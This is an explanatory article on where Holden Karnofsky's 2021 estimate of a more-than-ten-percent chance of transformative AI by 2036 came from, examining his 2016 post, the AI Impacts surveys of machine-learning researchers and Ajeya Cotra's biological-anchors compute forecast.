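# Open Philanthropy's 2021 estimate of more than a ten percent chance of transformative AI by 2036

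## What was claimed, and where the ten percent and the year 2036 came from

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *AI Timelines*, a September 2021 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, put the chance of its being developed at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had begun funding work on the risks of advanced AI around 2016. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

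Karnofsky presented the three figures as his overall conclusion from a set of technical reports. Open Philanthropy's own staff had written many of them to guide its "longtermist" grants, which are chosen for their effect on the very long-run future. The post is part of a series arguing that the 21st century could be the most important in human history because advanced AI may arrive in it. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, an instalment published on 17 August, Karnofsky (2021) gave the same three probabilities and added two more. If transformative AI comes, he saw at least an even chance that humans as we know them soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he saw at least an even chance that whatever takes over could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying his two-thirds probability of transformative AI by a half gives a third, and multiplying by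 a half again gives a sixth, which is close to the 15 to 30% chance he gave that this is the "most important century" in one sense or another.

That multiplication uses the figure for 2100, not the one for 2036. The 2036 figure matters for deciding what to fund now, because a grantmaker who sees a 10% chance of transformative AI within fifteen years doesn't have decades to wait for better information, as one who expects it in 2090 would.

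Karnofsky wrote in the first person and disclosed that he helped run the organisation behind many of his sources. Readers have disputed how far the estimate was also Open Philanthropy's own, although its staff wrote in *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* that the organisation has no institutional view on AI.

### What counts as transformative AI

More than a ten percent chance of what, though? Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had given the term two definitions. The rough one is AI that sets off a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Since "comparable" leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, which an AI technology meets by fitting any one of these descriptions:

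- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing some technology that goes on to drive a transition of that size.
- AI systems that could do the tasks making up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its total wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology with AI at its centre, once it is advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

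Neither definition strictly implies the other, but Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. He had the detailed definition in mind when he made his 2016 forecast.

He meant the term to be loose. It can include systems that lack many human abilities, and he believed that there were many possible paths to transformative AI, some of which would not involve copying most of what a brain does. Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher whose forecast of computing needs became one of the main inputs to the 2021 estimate, gave a similar reason in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). She and her colleagues wanted a term for whatever could be "really intensely good or intensely bad" about AI progress, without first deciding whether it would be a single unified program.

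By 2021 Karnofsky's wording had become looser still: "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future." That would be hard to forecast on its own, so in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* he tied it to PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA is an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He thought it would be transformative because of a feedback loop. New ideas come from minds, and the supply of human minds grows slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves and find cheaper ways to build more PASTA systems, so more ideas would lead to more minds, which would produce more ideas. PASTA is the central case of what he forecast, but the forecast is a little wider. In August it covered anything "PASTA-like enough" to count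 as transformative AI, and in September he wrote only "transformative AI".

The sources behind the estimate forecast milestones other than transformative AI. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, an Open Philanthropy report of March 2021, Davidson forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but its definition varies. In a 2014 survey, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom described it as a system able to carry out "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. The later survey that Karnofsky used in 2021 asked, roughly, about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

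The difference between such wordings can be large. In a 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser tried to make HLMI precise by defining it as a machine that can match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after six months of training or less, at no more than 10,000 times that worker's cost. A machine that cost 10,000 times as much as a worker would meet this definition but would replace hardly anyone.

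Cotra used yet another threshold for transformative AI. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*, she said that her report defined the term concretely as AI capable of speeding up economic growth tenfold. The world economy grows by two or three percent a year, so she meant growth of twenty or thirty percent, which would double the economy every three or four years instead of every few decades.

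AGI is stricter than PASTA, because a system that could run every laboratory on earth but couldn't do the work of a lawyer or a novelist would be PASTA without being AGI. HLMI in its every-task form is also stricter than PASTA. Transformative AI is the most permissive of these terms, since under the 2016 definition even a leap in surveillance might qualify. Cotra's standard is hard to rank because it measures AI's effect on the economy, while the others measure what AI can do. It is demanding, though, since even AI that tripled the growth rate would not meet it.

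In a footnote to the September post, Karnofsky wrote that all the milestones in his sources describe AI at least as capable as PASTA, so the sources' probabilities should if anything be underestimates for PASTA, though he did not think this a major issue. The inference holds for AGI: if every AGI is also a PASTA, then PASTA cannot arrive later than AGI, and its probability by any given date must be at least as high. The inference is weaker for surveys, because Müller and Bostrom's "most human professions" could leave out scientists altogether. Karnofsky also reports in his summary that AI researchers who were asked a slightly different question gave much later dates, which suggests that their answers depend on phrasing as well as difficulty.

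### The post of May 2016

The ten percent figure dates from 2016, five years before the estimate that drew on the reports. On 6 May 2016, Karnofsky wrote on Open Philanthropy's website that the organisation planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. In explaining the plan, he put the chance of transformative AI within the next twenty years at 10% or more. The year 2036 has no significance beyond being twenty years after 2016.

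He was fairly, but not highly, confident that a maximally thorough investigation would arrive at a figure of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. He called very high uncertainty the only defensible position and allowed that the whole exercise might be futile. He wrote that AI would probably have been a focus area for Open Philanthropy even without the 10% claim, but that the claim was important to ranking AI as highly as he and his colleagues intended to.

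Karnofsky first considered evidence from expert opinion, drawing on Muehlhauser's review. Muehlhauser had found that most surveys questioned people who were not AI scientists, who were enthusiasts for human-level AI, or who had not been selected by an objective criterion. The exception was the part of Müller and Bostrom's survey that went to the hundred most cited living AI scientists. It asked for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

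| Probability of HLMI | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

The 10% date falls before 2036 on either measure, and Karnofsky counted that as support. Using the mean, it falls only two years before that year.

He did not trust the survey much, mainly because the scientists were answering off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts that anyone could investigate. Their dates might be too early, because people who answer such surveys may be unusually keen on the technology, or too late, if they were extrapolating from decades of modest funding and had not allowed for the money then coming in. Google had paid $500 million for the AI company DeepMind, and OpenAI's backers had just committed $1 billion. Muehlhauser also worried that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may tend to say ten to fifty years,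 since less than ten feels rash and more than fifty feels overconfident. He judged from a chart of published predictions that the median forecast had moved back by about a year with every passing year. If that is how experts produce their dates, a date of 2024 or 2034 for a 10% chance reflects forecasters' habits and is very little evidence about AI. Muehlhauser still gave the surveys some credit, because experts might have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away, and they had not.

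Hardware trends were even less informative. The usual method is to estimate how much computation a brain performs and then project when a computer that powerful will become affordable. By one approach, associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, such a computer was already affordable, at about $3 an hour. Other estimates in Muehlhauser's review ranged from around 2019 to 2087. Estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. He also pointed out that the agreement between hardware trends and expert opinion proves little, because the best-known hardware extrapolations had circulated for years and may well have shaped the experts' views.

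Karnofsky said he put much more weight on a long series of private conversations with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, than on surveys or trends. (Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.) They discussed whether AI would advance through a very large number of specialised insights, each good for one kind of task, or through a few general methods that work almost everywhere. Karnofsky thought that both neuroscience and the record of AI research were compatible with either answer, but recent results had moved him towards the general methods. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, had cut the best error rate in a standard image-recognition contest from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. The same family of techniques had improved speech recognition, learned to play many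 Atari games without tuning for each one, and helped to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He saw a realistic possibility that further work on deep learning, plus perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of the same generality, would be enough for transformative AI.

To examine that possibility, the three advisers had spent several months listing "core open problems", meaning kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not yet reproduced in machines. Open Philanthropy organised a meeting with three more early-career researchers, and all six continued to refine the document. Karnofsky concluded that the number of problems was not clearly large, though the group might have failed to think of many. He thought several might share a solution or be solved by further improvements in deep learning, and that none clearly required a long series of major breakthroughs or decades of trial and error. He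 contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where several hard steps can be named in advance and some involve slow experiments and regulators. The group could name problems that might be very difficult, such as unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data), but could give no reason to be confident that progress on them would stall.

Karnofsky wrote that the subjective views of the people working on the document, taken together, pointed to a 10% or greater probability of transformative AI within twenty years. This estimate from a handful of people matches the published ten percent exactly and is the closest thing to a source for it.

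Karnofsky acknowledged that his three main advisers were close friends and relatively junior, and that they were not a representative sample. He had also discussed the conclusions, in confidence and often briefly, with a significant number of other researchers, and had seen few signs that they found them unreasonable. He did not expect to convince outsiders, who would have had to build their own trusting relationships with technical advisers or become experts themselves. This was awkward for anyone who wanted to rely on the number in 2016, because outsiders could check the survey and the hardware trends, which Karnofsky gave little weight, but not his conversations with advisers and researchers.

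### The charge of Pascal's mugging

Philosophers use the term "Pascal's mugging" for an argument that multiplies an enormous payoff by a probability nobody can prove is negligible. Such an argument can justify spending money on almost anything. Karnofsky had criticised arguments of this kind before, including arguments for working on AI risk, so he needed to explain why his ten percent was different.

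He agreed that being unable to prove a probability very low is no reason to call it reasonably high. He said his figure came from an investigation that could have produced a different one. He would have assigned a much lower probability if the list of core open problems had looked longer and more varied, or if the advisers had given different odds at the end of the investigation. Secondarily, he would have thought quite differently if the surveys had put the 10% date much later, or if hardware trends had clearly put brain-level computers several decades away.

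He also argued that ten percent lies in a range where he could tell one probability from another. For comparison, he named developments that might look about as likely as transformative AI to someone who had not studied them, but to which he gave a chance of 5% or less over the same twenty years. These included meat from stem cells that competes with ordinary meat, and a cancer drug that works on many cancers as well as Gleevec, a famously effective leukaemia drug, works on its own targets.

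The reply answers the charge as stated, because ten percent is not a tiny probability that matters only when multiplied by a giant payoff, and Karnofsky named evidence that would have changed his mind. It does less to show that the figure was right. The two findings that would have moved him most were both judgements by the same small group of his friends, so his main safeguard against error was that they might have disagreed with him. He added that his best guess was very unlikely to fall below 10% without at least six to twelve months of further work, but this was a prediction about his own opinion, which could have been stable and still wrong.

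### The same ten percent, five years later

Between the two posts, the deadline stayed at 2036 while the time left shrank from twenty years to fifteen, which should ordinarily lower the probability. Neither post calculates by how much, but we can estimate it by assuming that transformative AI has the same chance, *p*, of arriving each year. The chance of getting through twenty years without it is then (1 − *p*)²⁰, which equals 90% when *p* is about 0.53%. If five years pass without transformative AI and the yearly chance stays the same, the probability of its arriving in the remaining fifteen is 1 − (1 − 0.0053)¹⁵, or about 7.6%. To give 10% again in 2021, a forecaster would have to raise the yearly chance to about 0.70%, an increase of a third.

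The result depends on assuming a constant yearly chance, which nobody involved believed in. If the yearly chance instead starts near zero in 2016 and climbs steadily, the first five years account for only a sixteenth of the total, and 10% over twenty years shrinks to about 9.4% over the last fifteen. Someone who had always put most of the probability in the later years would hardly need to change their estimate. Both figures are also lower bounds, so "at least 10%" in 2016 and "more than 10%" in 2021 could each have meant 15%. We can conclude at most that by 2021 Karnofsky expected somewhat faster AI progress than an unchanged constant-chance forecast would imply, or that he had always thought a late arrival more likely.

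### Did the reports produce the number or test it?

According to Karnofsky, he and some colleagues suspected several years before 2021 that the "most important century" hypothesis could be true, and they wanted to look for "fatal flaws" in it before acting on it too much. They first talked to AI researchers, economists and others. These conversations went badly because Karnofsky and his colleagues had picked up most of the arguments from other people and could not state them clearly enough to give anyone a fair chance of refuting them. Open Philanthropy therefore focused on producing technical reports, which would give critics something specific to dispute, and then commissioned outside experts to review most of them. Some of the reviewers disagreed with the reports on significant points, but Karnofsky saw no case in which a report contradicted a clear expert consensus, and he ended up believing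 the hypothesis more strongly than before.

By Karnofsky's account, the reports were tests of an earlier forecast, and the chronology supports him, at least for 2036. Davidson explained in a footnote that he chose the year partly so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's 2016 statement. (He gave the statement as "more than 10%"; the post has "at least 10%".) Karnofsky's 2016 post had also already drawn on a survey of AI scientists, a comparison between computers and brains, and a look at past AI hype, and had asked how much argument such an extreme forecast needed. The reports pursued those questions at far greater length, though the history of past AI hype that Karnofsky cited in 2021 was Muehlhauser's work from 2016.

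The reports were a real test in one respect, since a researcher at Open Philanthropy could publish a number below Karnofsky's. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%. But the hypothesis being tested was about the whole century, so a report could fail to refute it and still contain very little evidence about 2036. Open Philanthropy also acted before it had the results. Karnofsky had announced the priority on AI in 2016, based on the ten percent estimate. The reports may have had much more influence on his estimates of 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100, because in 2016 he gave his own number only for the next twenty years.

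Some of the same people were involved in both estimates. Cotra (2020) noted at the start of her draft of *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* that the project had emerged from discussions with Amodei and Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. She added that the work had broadened considerably since then, that readers should not take it to represent either man's views, and that the conclusions were her own. But Amodei had been one of the three advisers behind the original ten percent, so her forecast is not a wholly independent check on it.

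## The survey of AI researchers: about twenty percent by 2036

The first row of Karnofsky's summary table is a survey of machine-learning researchers. It was less closely tied to him than Cotra's forecast was, although Open Philanthropy helped to fund it. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop, ran the survey with three researchers at Oxford and Yale. The first answers came in on 3 May 2016, three days before Karnofsky published his ten percent estimate, so he can't have taken it from the results.

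### Who answered, and what the question was

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. People with strong opinions about the future of AI might be more likely to answer a survey about it, so the team offered payment and did not mention the subject in the invitation. Respondents had spent less time in the field than non-respondents (8.6 years against 11.1, on average) and had fewer citations. This probably matters little, since neither seniority nor citations predicted when a respondent expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

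The team defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The team told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider when machines could do the work, not when anyone would adopt them. The full wording is in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The team deliberately set a higher bar than the "most human professions" of the Müller and Bostrom survey, which Karnofsky had used in 2016.

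### From three answers each to one curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of those who got the HLMI question had to say how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. The other half had to give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (The paper lists these periods as 10, 25 and 50 years. AI Impacts' fuller account, which tabulates the answers, has 10, 20 and 40, and blames a typo for the 40.)

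Three points don't make a forecast for every year, so Grace and colleagues filled in the rest. For each person they found the gamma curve, a smooth curve that starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, that came closest to the three points. They then averaged the heights of all the curves in each year:

*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)]

Here *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability of HLMI by year *t* on respondent *i*'s curve, and *n* is the number of respondents. Suppose there were four respondents, and the probability by 2036 was 60% on one curve and 4% on each of the other three. The combined probability would be 18%, which none of the four believes. A gamma curve also has to approach 100% eventually, so the method cannot represent the view that HLMI may never come.

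The combined curve reaches 10% in 2025, nine years after the survey, and 50% in 2061. The paper's text gives no HLMI figure for 2036, so readers have to estimate it from the graph. Karnofsky, like Cotra before him, read it as about 20%. In 2022, Simon and Vasco read 25% from the same graph in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, though their readings for 2060 and 2100 were within a point of his. A straight line between the two published points gives 22% for 2036.

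Like Karnofsky's own figure from 2016, these numbers need lowering for the five years that had passed by 2021. The curve didn't reach 10% until 2025, so it was below 10% in 2021. Subtracting the full 10 points from Karnofsky's 20% and rescaling gives the lowest possible result, (20 − 10)/(100 − 10), or about 11%. If the curve was at 5% in 2021, the result is about 16%. Either way, the estimate stays above ten percent, but by a smaller margin than the summary table suggests.

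### Asking for a year or for a probability

Researchers' forecasts depended on how the question was asked. Their median answer to when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% was 40 years, but their median estimate of the chance within 40 years was 30%, rather than the 50% that consistent answers would have given. AI Impacts found the same pattern in most of the survey's other forecasts: people expect things later when they have to put a probability on a given year. Grace and colleagues knew of this effect from earlier work on forecasting, but found no clear guidance on which way of asking produces better predictions, so they averaged the two.

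| What machines can do | Years until a 10% chance (median) | Years until a 50% chance (median) | Chance within 20 years, by 2036 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 15 | 40 | 10% |
| The job of an AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 1% |
| Every occupation | 50 | 90 | 0.01% |

The last column matters because twenty years from 2016 is 2036. Half of the people who got the HLMI question therefore gave a probability for exactly the year Karnofsky cared about, so no curve-fitting is needed. Their median answer was 10%, half of his 20%.

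Part of the gap comes from how the question was asked. In the other half of the sample, the median respondent put a 10% chance of HLMI 15 years away and a 50% chance 40 years away, and a straight line between those points gives about 18% at 20 years. The rest comes from using the mean instead of the median. A few respondents who think HLMI is close can raise the mean a lot, and nobody can offset them by answering below zero. The mean is a sensible choice for someone who thinks all respondents are equally likely to be right. But a reader who sees "expert survey implies a ~20% probability" will probably assume that the typical researcher gave that number, when the typical researcher gave a lower one.

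### Asking about tasks or about jobs

The second wording effect is far larger. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about "full automation of labor" instead of HLMI, meaning the time when machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than people. These respondents considered a few particular jobs, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, before considering all occupations together. Their averaged curve reached 50% after 122 years, in 2138, 77 years later than for HLMI.

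This order is wrong, because jobs consist of tasks. Once machines can do every task, they can do every job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. No respondent gave contradictory answers, but the wording alone moved the date by most of a century. It also changed the median probability at twenty years by a factor of a thousand, as the table shows.

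The HLMI question is the one people quote, partly because more researchers answered it. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 259 people did, which leaves at most 93 of the 352 for full automation. But the number of people who received a question doesn't show which wording brings out their real beliefs. When Grace announced the results of a later round in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), she acknowledged that the headline date "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation.

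Including the answers about full automation changes the estimate for 2036 less than one might expect, if we use averaged curves. The averaged curve for full automation reaches 10% in 2036, so giving the two questions equal weight lowers Karnofsky's 20% to 15%. With the median answers for 2036, the same weighting lowers 10% to 5%. Both methods are reasonable, but only the averaged curves support "more than 10%". The averaged 10% for full automation also depends on a minority of respondents. At least half of those who gave a probability for 2036 put it at 0.01% or less, so nearly all of the average must come from other people's much higher answers.

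Respondents gave the job of AI researcher a median 1% chance of being automatable by 2036 (middle row of the table). They knew this job better than any other in the survey, and it is also the closest one to scientific research, which PASTA, the system at the centre of Karnofsky's forecast, would automate.

The choice of experts does not appear to be the problem. The computer scientist Toby Walsh put a nearly identical HLMI question to a broader group in 2017. Grace and colleagues report that the median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among his AI experts and 2065 among his roboticists, compared with 2057 in their own survey. But because the two surveys used nearly the same wording, their agreement does not resolve the wording problem.

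### Karnofsky's doubts

Karnofsky published *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* on 24 August 2021, two weeks before the post with the summary table. In it, he called this survey the best of its kind but gave it little weight. He thought the much later dates the researchers gave for full automation, and for automating AI research, implied that they "simply weren't thinking very hard about the questions". He judged the survey consistent with his own probabilities, "though potentially not very informative".

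Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about when HLMI would arrive, and 39% answered "a lot" or "a great deal", while 33% chose "a little" or "very little". These are self-reports, and the whole questionnaire took about twelve minutes. But even people who have thought hard about a question can give unstable answers if there is no good way to work it out.

Karnofsky's own post gives reasons to believe this. He found no scale of impressiveness that experts would agree on and could use to project AI progress forward. He had often seen one researcher call a new result huge while another called it minor. AI also doesn't pick up abilities in the order that people do. Computers, for example, played superhuman chess long before they could reliably tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. If nobody has such a scale, more thought won't supply one, and averaging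 many experts' forecasts can cancel out their individual errors but not the errors they share.

In the September post, Karnofsky raised a different doubt, that building AI and forecasting it are separate skills. He wrote that relying on AI researchers for these dates is like relying on solar energy companies, or oil companies, to forecast climate change, since they know part of the picture. Grace and colleagues had raised the same worry in 2017, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts predicted political events worse than crude statistical extrapolations did. They replied that technology often progresses quite regularly over long periods, even when individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, and that researchers could draw on that regularity.

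The survey's data give some support to the doubt about whether the forecasts reflect expertise in machine learning. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence within 30 years, while those who took it in North America expected an even chance within 74 years. If expertise were behind the forecasts, we would expect them to vary with seniority or citations rather than with where someone went to university.

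Karnofsky kept the survey in the table to support a narrower claim, that his probabilities "do not contradict any particular expert consensus". Poor evidence can be enough for that, as Muehlhauser had argued about earlier surveys. Agreement among researchers that HLMI was a century away would have contradicted Karnofsky's estimate, but they had no settled view. Their median answer in 2016 was 10% under one wording of the question and almost zero under another. Almost any estimate would be compatible with the views of a group this divided. Karnofsky also said plainly that no robust consensus like the one on the need to act on climate change supported his estimate.

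### The 2022 and 2023 rounds

AI Impacts has repeated the survey twice with nearly the same questions. (Another team recontacted some of the 2016 respondents in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), but changed the definition of HLMI, so the dates aren't directly comparable.) Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report both rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). They too give no figure for 2036, so the fourth column below is a rough estimate from a straight line drawn between each round's 10% and 50% dates.

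| Round | Respondents | HLMI: 10% and 50% dates | HLMI by 2036, roughly | Full automation: 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 and 2061 | 22% | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 and 2060 | 19% | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 and 2047 | 28% | 2116 |

The 2022 round took place less than a year after Karnofsky's post, and its results would have barely changed his table. In the 2023 round, little more than a year later, the date for an even chance of HLMI was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two rounds. The shift doesn't seem to be explained by a change in who answered, because the 2023 round added authors from four more publication venues, but their opinions were similar to those of the NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML authors.

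Question wording still affected the answers in 2023. Respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI put it 17 years off, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for set years implied 34 years. The forecast for full automation was still about 70 years later than the one for HLMI, and it did not reach a 10% chance until 2037. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap between the HLMI and full-automation forecasts. They note that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that only the full-automation question followed questions about particular jobs.

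The 2023 round was still the most recent large expert survey in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), so its 28% is three years old. More recent evidence suggests that AI experts have been too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, but still expected slower progress than occurred. Those forecasts covered only months, however, so the experts' forecasts for 2036 are not necessarily too cautious as well.

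## The training-compute forecast: eighteen percent by 2036

The survey respondents gave dates without showing how they had reached them. Cotra's 2020 draft, which most readers call Bio Anchors, sets out its assumptions one by one, so anyone who disagrees with one can change it and see the effect on the forecast. In a summary for lay readers on 31 August 2021, Karnofsky called Bio Anchors the forecast he found most informative about transformative AI, though he considered its complexity a drawback.

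Training an AI system is a long process of trial and error that takes a lot of computation, especially for bigger systems and harder tasks. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a single system, or model, capable of transforming the world, and then when somebody could afford that much. Her best guess was an 18% chance by 2036.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) explains in *Biological Anchors* that Cotra thought transformative AI might more plausibly come from many interacting systems than from a single giant training run, much as the industrial revolution came from many technologies. But the single run is a crude, expensive method whose cost she could estimate. If somebody finds a cheaper method, transformative AI will come sooner than the forecast. It will come later if computation turns out not to be the main obstacle, since developers also need researchers, experiments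 and a way to let a model practise the important tasks a huge number of times. Because the forecast could be wrong in either direction, Cotra treated it as a central estimate.

### A model ten times the size of a brain

The calculation starts with the human brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, estimated the brain's computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. He concluded that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a ten-thousand-fold range, would probably be enough to match the brain, with a central figure of about 10¹⁵. Alexander summarizes the reasoning: the brain has roughly 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between nerve cells), each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to about one FLOP.

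Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times the central figure, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, in case artificial networks use computation less efficiently than brains do. As part of her evidence, she compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. She also compared AI systems with animals of similar computing power.

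Most of the comparisons with inventions have nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. Someone using them in 2000 or 2040 would have concluded that AI algorithms were about equally far behind the brain, although the algorithms would have been very different. Few readers noticed this until 2026, when David Schneider-Joseph pointed it out in a comment that Alexander repeated in *Open Thread 422*. The animal comparisons do involve real AI systems, but they are hard to score. Guille Costa, an Open Philanthropy intern, compared AI systems with honeybees and judged that AI could match the most impressive bee abilities he could identify, apparently with about a thousandth of the computation. That would suggest the tenfold allowance is too cautious, but Karnofsky noted that bees arguably do a wider variety of things.

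A neural network stores what it learns in adjustable numbers called parameters, and a network with more parameters needs more training data. Cotra used the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks to estimate that a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. It would be about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, which had 175 billion parameters.

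### How long each lesson takes

Cotra then calculated the training compute, *C*, with this formula:

*C* = *F* × *H* × (*K* × *P*ᵅ)

*F* is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much as a person can in one second. A language model processes three or four words in a subjective second. *P* is the number of parameters, and the expression in brackets is the number of training examples the model needs. Cotra based *K* and α on how existing systems behave. With α at about 0.8, doubling the parameters raises the number of examples needed by about 74%.

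Cotra called *H* the effective horizon length. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains it in a 2022 guide to her report as roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. One sentence is enough if the model answers true-or-false questions about sentences, but if it runs a company, the results of a decision might take years to appear.

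At a horizon of one subjective second, *C* is about 10³¹ FLOP. The model performs 10¹⁶ FLOP each second, so this is enough for about 10¹⁵ examples, or roughly three for every parameter. *C* is proportional to *H*, so a horizon of a thousand seconds (17 minutes) takes a thousand times as much compute, and one of a million seconds (12 days) takes a million times as much. Cotra named the horizon as her biggest source of uncertainty and thought that any value from one second to several years was plausible.

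Cotra's example of a short horizon was a customer-service system. A developer could train a model on internet text until it wrote passable English, then on call transcripts, and then on ratings of its own replies. A call lasts a few minutes at most, and much of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible sentences, which it can practise a word at a time. Cotra thought models trained this way could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people do.

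Scientific research may be different because it depends on learning unfamiliar skills quickly, an ability that evolution may have shaped in humans through feedback that took a generation to arrive. A model might need to attempt month-long projects an enormous number of times to acquire it. But long tasks can often be divided. For example, a model that has learned to add a good next sentence to a half-finished essay can write the whole essay by repeating that step, without training on complete essays. Nobody in 2020 knew how far research could be divided this way.

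### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra split the range of horizons into short, medium and long, and added three more ways of estimating the training compute from biology. She called the six possibilities anchors.

The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. A brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, performs about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised the median to about 10²⁸, partly because human designs usually fall short of nature's. Even the higher figure is far below the other anchors' estimates, probably because evolution has already done much of the optimization by the time a baby is born.

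The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by animals' nervous systems since neurons first evolved, about 10¹⁶ seconds ago. If 10²⁰ of these animals were alive at any moment, each performing 10⁵ FLOP per second, about as much as a nematode worm, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain-sized model but assumed a long horizon and only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

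The table lists the median training compute for each anchor with 2020 algorithms, as summarized by Epoch AI, and the anchors' weights from Cotra's report.

| Anchor | Length of each lesson | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Not specified | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Years | 10³³ | 10% |
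| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | Not specified | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | Not specified | Unknown | 10% |

Each median comes from a broad distribution. Cotra trimmed the low ends, reasoning that if a modest amount of computation were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model and profited from it. She gave no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP, roughly what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its system for playing the video game StarCraft. She also reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. These changes removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and barely affected the other distributions.

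The weights are judgements. Cotra gave the medium horizon the most because she thought developers would find some shortcuts for teaching long tasks, but perhaps not enough to cut the horizon from months to minutes. She put an 80% probability on the long-horizon compute requirement or a smaller one being sufficient, and said she could see how another person might put it closer to a third. All the anchors with smaller requirements fall within that 80%, so shrinking them in proportion would cut her 18% for 2036 to seven or eight percent.

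### When somebody could pay for it

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that price, the median training run for the medium horizon would have cost 300 quadrillion dollars, several hundred times the world's total wealth. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly three things change.

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of about a million. It had recently been halving more slowly, every three to four years, but she expected new chips to restore the older trend.

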